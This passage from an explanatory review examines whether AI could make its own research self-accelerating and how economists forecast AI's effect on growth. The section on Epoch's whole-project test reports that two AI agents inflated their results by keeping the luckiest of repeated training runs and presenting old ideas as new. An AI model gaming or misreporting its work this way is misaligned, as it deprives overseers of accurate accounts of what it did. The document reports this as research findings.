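If a laboratory's algorithms become twice as efficient, it must make improvements twice as fast to keep the same percentage growth rate. Laboratory 1 makes them only about 1.7 times as fast, so its growth rate falls by 13%. Laboratory 2 makes them about 2.3 times as fast, so its growth rate rises by 15%.

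This method doesn't require a complete theory of how people, chips and AI systems combine to produce discoveries, only measurements of how strongly each quantity currently responds to the others. But the answer applies only to the present. Shortages of chips, data or people can weaken these responses, so a total above one may not stay above one.

Cunningham and colleagues think temporary "growth spurts" are very likely, because AI will help with some parts of model training much more than others. For example, a training process might have two stages that each use half the computing power, with AI able to improve only the second. If AI makes the second stage ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the second stage needed no computing power, the whole process would be only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on the first stage.

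### Where the 15% threshold comes from

For real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

r × (effect of capabilities on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capabilities) > 1

The **returns to research, r**, are estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The calculation uses a 2024 estimate that efficiency has been tripling each year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have been growing two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips 3.3-fold, so research effort has also roughly tripled each year, and r is about 1.

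This calculation leaves out the computing power that laboratories use to run AI on research tasks, and no figures exist for spending on it. That spending was probably small until recently, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort is therefore probably growing faster now than the calculation assumes.

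**The effect of algorithms on capabilities** is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For example, Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166 in October 2026. Across past models, tripling the training compute has gone with a gain of about seven points. That gives an elasticity of 6.5, assuming better algorithms help exactly as much as more computing power.

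That assumption may be wrong, because some evidence suggests that recent algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once a laboratory stops making its training runs larger.

**The effect of capabilities on research effort.** They have almost no evidence for this factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be. With the other two factors at 1 and 6.5, it has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

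A one-point gain requires algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient, and when r is 1, finding them takes about 15% more research effort. Progress can sustain itself if the better AI supplies that extra effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15%.

### How good is the 9% estimate?

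Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no overall help at that time. By April 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same period.

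The 9% figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, since it comes from asking people how much faster they feel they work. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would lower the figure to 2% to 4% per point. The Anthropic survey also concerned a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

The fourfold gain also applies only to people's work, while research needs computing power too. If labour has a weight of one third in research, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, even a true fourfold gain in people's productivity raises total research effort by only about 3% a point.

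A different method also suggests that the loop is weak. If AI labour depends on both the quality of the AI and the computing power that runs it, the missing factor equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI, multiplied by a number that older studies estimate at 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. At 0.15, the whole budget would barely be enough.

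But the conclusion is less secure than these calculations make it look, because a newer estimate has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort were still only tripling, r would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to 7% a point, below the 9% estimate.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI's usefulness rose steeply. If the first seven points added nothing and the last nine produced the entire fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 15%, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep rising, and note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

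In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the model's calibration "very loose" and say the link from capabilities to algorithmic progress is its most uncertain part. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. On current evidence, the loop is more likely below the threshold than above it, but nobody has measured it well enough to be confident.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

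The core loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, but not AI that can run a hospital or negotiate a contract. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow capabilities that feed back into AI research from the broad ones that raise output in the rest of the economy. If only narrow capabilities accelerate, laboratories could improve their algorithms faster and faster while GDP hardly changes.

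They think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in software, games and much of mathematics. Other work may depend on data that nobody has collected, or on judgement that is hard to score. Firms would have to benefit from broad capabilities, but in a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

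Broad capabilities can also accelerate, but only if their gains from each further improvement in algorithms don't shrink too quickly. They might shrink if, say, ordinary scaling produced AI that beat people at optimising code but lacked the data needed for practical work. Narrow progress could also help broad capabilities. For example, an AI system optimising for benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples while in use, which would be useful for almost any task.

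The distinction between narrow and broad also applies within AI research. It is easy to check whether a change makes code run faster, but finding out whether a new architecture is good can require expensive experiments. AI could enormously speed up code optimization while doing little for architecture choice, which would produce one of the growth spurts described earlier.

### What the laboratories report

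OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's computing power had grown a lot over that period.

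OpenAI's researchers mostly used agents to write code, get technical help and monitor training runs. High-level planning accounted for very little of the agents' output. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them. Success varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

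Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. The company estimates that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, which is the most direct measure any laboratory has published. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to a report that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The same report compared Claude's choices of the next step in a research project with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

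That last result matters more than the code because choosing what to try next is part of research taste, which people often expect to be among the last human advantages. But Anthropic selected the decisions and scored them itself, and being right about one step is easier than directing a project for months.

Benchmarks suggest that AI can complete much longer tasks than this internal data indicates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Those based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. A model that relies on benchmark time horizons, as Tadepalli's does, could therefore badly overstate how much research AI can already do. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*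 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Epoch's test of a whole research project

None of these figures shows whether AI can make a discovery from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an attempt to find out. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing training method and 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access, and asked them to invent a better one. It then compared their results with those of a recent human-designed method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the paper on that method.

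Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but only 15% after adjusting for the fact that it made training much slower. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both systems made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups also presented old ideas as new. A laboratory that used such agents would need people to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents saved.

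Newer models that already had information about the human method did better but still couldn't match it. Fable 5 also couldn't match it when Epoch gave the model the paper. Some of the difficulty must therefore lie in carrying out the method.

This result comes from one hard task. Epoch compared the agents with a method that had worked well enough to publish, while most human research ideas fail, so a human researcher with the same budget and one attempt might not have matched it either. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier, so the result is better evidence of what agents could do in the summer of 2026 than of what they will do in 2027.

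*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a separate test on ordinary work at Epoch, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models met about 65% of the requirements. Eight months earlier, an Epoch researcher had tried to hand over similar tasks to AI, and it failed at all of them.

### How AI can do much of the research without sustaining an acceleration

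The threshold depends on how much extra research each improvement in AI brings, but most of the laboratories' figures measure how much AI is doing now. In a laboratory where AI has already tripled research effort, a new model that is one ECI point better might raise the gain from 3 times to 3.1 times. Research effort would then grow by only 3%, far below the 15% threshold, even though AI may be doing most of the research. To reach the threshold, the new model would have to raise the gain to about 3.45 times.

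A lot of activity can also produce little progress. METR had an AI agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, the small language model that Trammell suggests for experiments on parallel research. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. If agents generally use up the easy discoveries this quickly, laboratories could use ten times as much AI and get much less than ten times the progress.

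As more AI research is automated, the remaining human work matters more. Discussing its own data, OpenAI says it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Computing power for experiments may also be a limit.

AI progress could also accelerate without being self-sustaining. A forum comment, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), replots METR's graph of Anthropic models' scores on a capabilities index. The data fit a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. This is weak evidence because the graph includes few models. Even if the change is real, Anthropic was also adding chips and staff, and the acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue without those additions.

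Forecasters had thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. In a METR study from August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and highly accurate forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. He was forecasting automation, which might or might not lead to a self-sustaining acceleration.

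### What companies could measure

Much of the missing evidence already exists inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would like companies to publish, and most of it corresponds to a factor in their calculation:

| Data requested | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train models since 2024 | How fast algorithms are improving |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI, over time | How fast research effort is growing, and how much of it comes from AI |
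| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately | Growth in the kinds of human work that matter most |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training runs of different sizes | Whether better algorithms help as much as more computing power |
| AI's share of technical advances, and its results on real training problems | How much AI contributes to discovery |
| Randomised trials of more capable models | How much research productivity rises with capability |

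The last item would measure the factor that the calibration has to leave open. A company could give some teams a new model a few weeks before the others and compare their progress. It could also run randomised experiments like the one Ho and Whitfill proposed to learn whether chips or people limit progress more, but those would be expensive. As a much cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

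OpenAI's November report covers part of this list. It includes data on what agents cost relative to human labour and how researchers spend their time, as well as its own capabilities index. Companies have less reason to reveal how quickly their algorithms are improving, because rivals want that information.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of measures, partly to find out whether people can still oversee research that AI is doing. These include how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions, what AI systems have permission to do, and how often AI systems subvert the research process. The paper also proposes that companies compare AI's effect on safety research with its effect on capabilities research, since a laboratory that speeds up only capabilities research could become more dangerous even without self-sustaining acceleration.

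No single measure is reliable, but some are informative together. For example, if a company let AI make more of its important decisions while also finding more defects in AI's work, that would be a serious warning. One proposal is for companies to report commercially sensitive figures, such as the share of research spending that goes to computing power instead of people, confidentially to governments, which could then publish industry-wide totals.

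## How have economists received this work?

A small but growing number of academic economists have engaged with these models, without necessarily believing their forecasts. Very few economists expect the growth the models predict, yet hundreds have publicly called for urgent action on AI, though they may not have read the models.

### What economists have taken up

Academic economists have paid more attention to the argument for explosive growth than to the simulations. Trammell and Korinek's review of growth theory came out in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, and Davidson's latest paper resembles an economics journal article, with a theorem, a calibration and co-authors from an economics department. Kevin Bryan of the University of Toronto contributed a comment on AI agents to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a University of Chicago Press volume (Bryan 2025).

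Economists have paid less attention to the simulations. Karger and colleagues' survey of forecasts places Erdil and Besiroglu, along with Trammell and Korinek, at the optimistic end of research on AI and growth, but its summary of that research mentions neither the Full Takeoff Model nor GATE. The most detailed academic criticism of GATE still seems to be Golub's commissioned review and Benzell and Fradkin's podcast. Even this much interest is unusual in the profession. The Economist's *Meet the world’s top AI-pilled economists* (2026) reports that most academic economists "seem oddly uninterested" in studying AI's effects, and that the centre of the field is moving away from universities.

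Charles Jones has probably done the most to bring the debate to other economists, through an essay in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very quickly and will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak at the Manifest forecasting conference, expects much faster growth than Jones does but credits him with considering powerful AI more carefully than many economists do.

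The critics and the forecasting groups agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) summarises Jones and Tonetti's view as explosive growth with a 75-year delay, so their dispute with the forecasting groups is more about when such growth would happen than whether it can. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

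Jones illustrates the bottlenecks in slides for a Stanford reunion (2026). Software is 2% of US GDP, so with weak links, an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer. This is a good argument against the view that cheap code alone will transform the economy, but a weaker one against the forecasting groups, who expect AI software to take over tasks that people do now. Those tasks account for far more than 2% of GDP.

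### Kevin Bryan's case against a fast takeoff

When Bryan reviewed several books on the economics of AI for the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2026, he persuaded the journal to let him include *Situational Awareness*, an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicts very rapid AI progress. On Benzell and Fradkin's podcast, Justified Posteriors, Bryan said he tells students to read and believe the essay's first chapter, on the technology. He is willing to take his technical forecast for 2030 from researchers at AI laboratories, but he doesn't accept their views on how the technology will affect the economy.

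His main objection is that organisations take up new technology slowly, in four stages:

1. Individuals use it to do their existing tasks faster.
2. Organisations use it for existing tasks.
3. Organisations take on new tasks that it has made worthwhile.
4. New tasks become possible that also need suppliers, regulators or other outsiders to change.

Students and programmers reached the first stage with AI almost immediately. Bryan hasn't come across a large established organisation that has reached the third stage for anything important. Self-driving taxis belong to the fourth stage, as container shipping did. The taxis could give demonstration rides about ten years ago, but Toronto still has none. Bryan also points out that a COVID vaccine existed in January 2020, and blames governments for the time it took to reach people.

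Fradkin replied that people find ways to get products that are obviously good, and that smartphones and AI chatbots spread much faster than earlier technologies. He also suggested that places with few restrictions on AI could out-produce the rest of society. Benzell reported Trammell's similar argument that a single country willing to save and invest enough would eventually overwhelm the others.

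A country with 1% of world output that grew by 10% a year, while everyone else grew by 3%, would need about 70 years to match the rest of the world combined. At 30% a year, it would need about 20 years. Trammell's reply therefore works best if at least one country can grow explosively, which Bryan doubts.

Bryan's objection applies much less to AI research. A laboratory can use its own models without waiting for regulators or customers, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't stop a software loop. Bryan regularly asks senior people at the laboratories when AI will make a discovery as important to the next model as the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 result on how to balance a model's size against its training data. Their answers range from 2027 to 2029.

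Bryan doesn't think such discoveries imply a takeoff, because whether one happens depends on what else holds science back. He called AI's effect on science, including AI research, "the whole game," and wants economists to measure how much each input contributes to progress in particular sciences and in robotics.

### What economists forecast

The best evidence on whether economists agree with the forecasting groups is the study by Karger and colleagues, of which Bryan is a co-author. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents first gave forecasts for the US economy based on everything they believed about AI. They then gave forecasts for three scenarios describing what AI could do by 2030, at human cost and reliability:

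- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and cuts years of research to months or days.

On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The table shows each group's median forecasts for annual GDP growth in 2045–2049 and for labour force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work) at the start of 2050. Participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

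| Group | Growth, own view | Growth, rapid scenario | Participation, own view | Participation, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Accurate forecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

No group's median forecast was close to 30% growth, even in the rapid scenario. For 2025–2029, the median economist forecast growth of 2.5% a year, or 3.3% in that scenario. But 2.5% is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison, which were all close to 2%.

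The employment effects are larger. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labor force participation in the economists' rapid scenario, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Unemployment rises much less, to 6% in 2050 in the economists' forecasts and 8% in the AI experts', because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

In their written explanations, economists most often said that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips, according to Karger and colleagues' summary. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

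The economists' median for the rapid scenario looks low even compared with academic models. In Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, growth reaches 9.6% in 2040, despite the weak links in their model. The comparison isn't exact, because respondents could allow for war, regulation and people choosing to stop work, which Jones and Tonetti leave out. The median economist gave a 10% chance that growth in the rapid scenario would be 1% or less in 2045–2049. Bryan called 1% growth in such a world "a little crazy", because it is hard to write down a model with bottlenecks that strong.

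Economists were also very unsure about that scenario. Averaging their probability distributions gives a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% a year by 2050.

The sample is small and selective. Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. Participants were younger and more often European than the economists invited, though adjusting for experience and location barely changed the results. Fradkin, who took part, worried that people interested in AI were more likely to respond. If so, the profession may expect even less growth than the survey found. The survey website also displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards past trends.

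### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

In 2025, Cunningham argued that forecasters disagreed mostly about how fast AI would improve, and much less about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' forecasts by source. For growth to 2030, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounts for 16% of the variation, and disagreement about the pace of AI progress accounts for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty.

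The pace of AI progress matters so little partly because these economists don't expect it to change growth much. Their median growth forecast to 2030 is about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the other two combined. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 20% or more, and another quarter gave it less than 7%. Raising that probability from 7% to 20% should raise an economist's overall growth forecast by only about 0.13 percentage points. The same disagreement would matter far more among people who thought rapid progress would bring 30% growth.

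This also suggests that faster AI progress may not change economists' minds about growth. Another panel, surveyed in February 2026, gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made similar economic forecasts.

Respondents may also have imagined different kinds of AI. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because those who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. But slower robotics would leave many physical tasks to people, and in a weak-link model those tasks could hold growth back considerably. Some respondents who forecast low growth in the rapid scenario may therefore have had partial automation in mind, and even the forecasting groups' models can produce much lower growth in that case.

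Karger and colleagues also asked economists about policy, and they preferred retraining for displaced workers, which 72% supported. Only 14% supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. The median economist thought spending an extra 0.4% of GDP a year on AI research and infrastructure would add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030, which would make the economy about 1% larger over five years. Even economists who expect modest growth therefore seem to think more investment in AI would pay off fairly quickly, and 56% supported the extra spending.

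### The July 2026 statement

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published the statement "We Must Act Now". Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham organised it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Nearly 2,000 people had signed within two days.

The signatories agree that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. They say this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, bringing risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as big gains in living standards. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build institutions that steer it in a direction that "complements humans and benefits society".

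Signing the statement doesn't imply support for any growth model. It contains no growth rate, no estimate of how much work AI will automate and no account of how AI would speed up research. Its claims about AI's power and economic effects are about what "may" or "could" happen, so someone who gave explosive growth a 5% chance could honestly sign it. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes it as neither a policy platform nor a set of predictions. Axios (2026) attributes the breadth of support to wording that was "tight and vague".

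Acemoglu signed although he still expected AI to add less than 1% to productivity over a decade. He said he signed because of the call to steer AI towards complementing people, which he has advocated for over a decade. He had refused to sign the first version and helped to revise it, according to a post quoted by the economics writer Noah Smith on the blog Noahpinion. The other laureates who signed include Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn*.

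Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, didn't sign the open letter, though he would have used stronger language about AI's power than "may" and "could". In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, published in Geek Way, he doubts that AI will transform the economy in an unprecedented way by 2030, but his main objection is to building new controls before anyone knows what the effects will be. The economist John Cochrane made a similar objection, saying he was glad no policymaker had decided to steer the steam engine.

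Smith refused to sign because it might associate him with policies the organisers hadn't yet proposed. He also thinks steering is impractical, because inventors can't tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or help them. Employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 are about the same as before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson's data show employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI falling by more than 4% a year, a decline that such averages could hide. But Karger and colleagues cite Danish research that found a similar decline with no strong link to whether firms had adopted AI.

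The statement shows that more economists now think AI could be extremely important, but not that they agree on what will happen. Brynjolfsson spoke of "a notable change in the profession", as quoted by The Next Web. A month before the statement, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists about AI and jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

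Economists can also forecast modest growth from AI and still be concerned about it. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because breaking one essential link can do great damage. An AI system that is superhuman only at programming might add little to GDP, but someone could use it to attack the financial system.

### Are economists neglecting the main questions?

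Joel Becker of METR thinks academic economists are "dropping the ball". In *Economists, mobilize*, he builds on his colleague Cunningham's argument that economists should treat AI as urgently as the Second World War or COVID if there is more than a 10% chance that it will surpass people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years. Becker compares economists' reaction to that of his family, who laughed when he arrived at Heathrow in gloves and a mask in March 2020.

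Becker wants economists to work on how soon AI could sharply speed up AI research, how soon superintelligence might follow, and what governments should do about it. He considers studies of how older AI systems affect particular workers much less important. He suggests randomised trials of AI on real technical work, repeated surveys of technical workers' productivity, and better theories of what measured speed-ups mean. He thinks economists could contribute quickly because so few people work on these questions, and says METR's own research falls "embarrassingly short" of what the questions deserve. He exempts Jones from his criticism of economists.

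Bryan agrees that economists should be studying whether AI can automate science, and he expects that in five years nobody will read today's experiments on ten-minute tasks. But he doesn't share Becker's view that the spread of AI through the economy is a secondary question. The survey supports Bryan, at least for forecasts of growth and employment, because economists disagree much more about the effects of AI than about the pace of its progress. Becker's priorities make more sense for someone worried about losing control of AI, which could happen before GDP changes much.

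Economists also have reason to be cautious. New technologies have often taken decades to raise productivity, and technologists have made confident mistakes about jobs. Smith cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who predicted that radiologists would disappear within years, but their hiring and pay boomed. Bad forecasts can also lead to bad policy. Bryan says that anyone who believed in growth of 10% a year should want the government to borrow all it can and spend it on making chips, much as GATE's planner would. He also fears that exaggerated predictions of job losses will lead states to ban data centres before AI has produced new medicines.

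Caution about forecasts isn't a reason to avoid the subject. Becker's argument requires only a 10% chance of very capable AI, and the economists in the survey gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. A better justification for the lack of research is that AI companies hold most of the data economists would need to study automated research.

The British government has begun to address this by setting up an AI Economics Institute. Its chair, Simon Johnson, shared the 2024 Nobel prize with Acemoglu and also signed the July statement. The institute will build models and scenarios of AI's effects on the whole economy, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. More than 30 firms, including Rolls-Royce and BT, have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work, which should help answer Bryan's questions about adoption. Answering Becker's questions depends on the AI laboratories, and the institute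 planned a separate working group with Anthropic, OpenAI and others.
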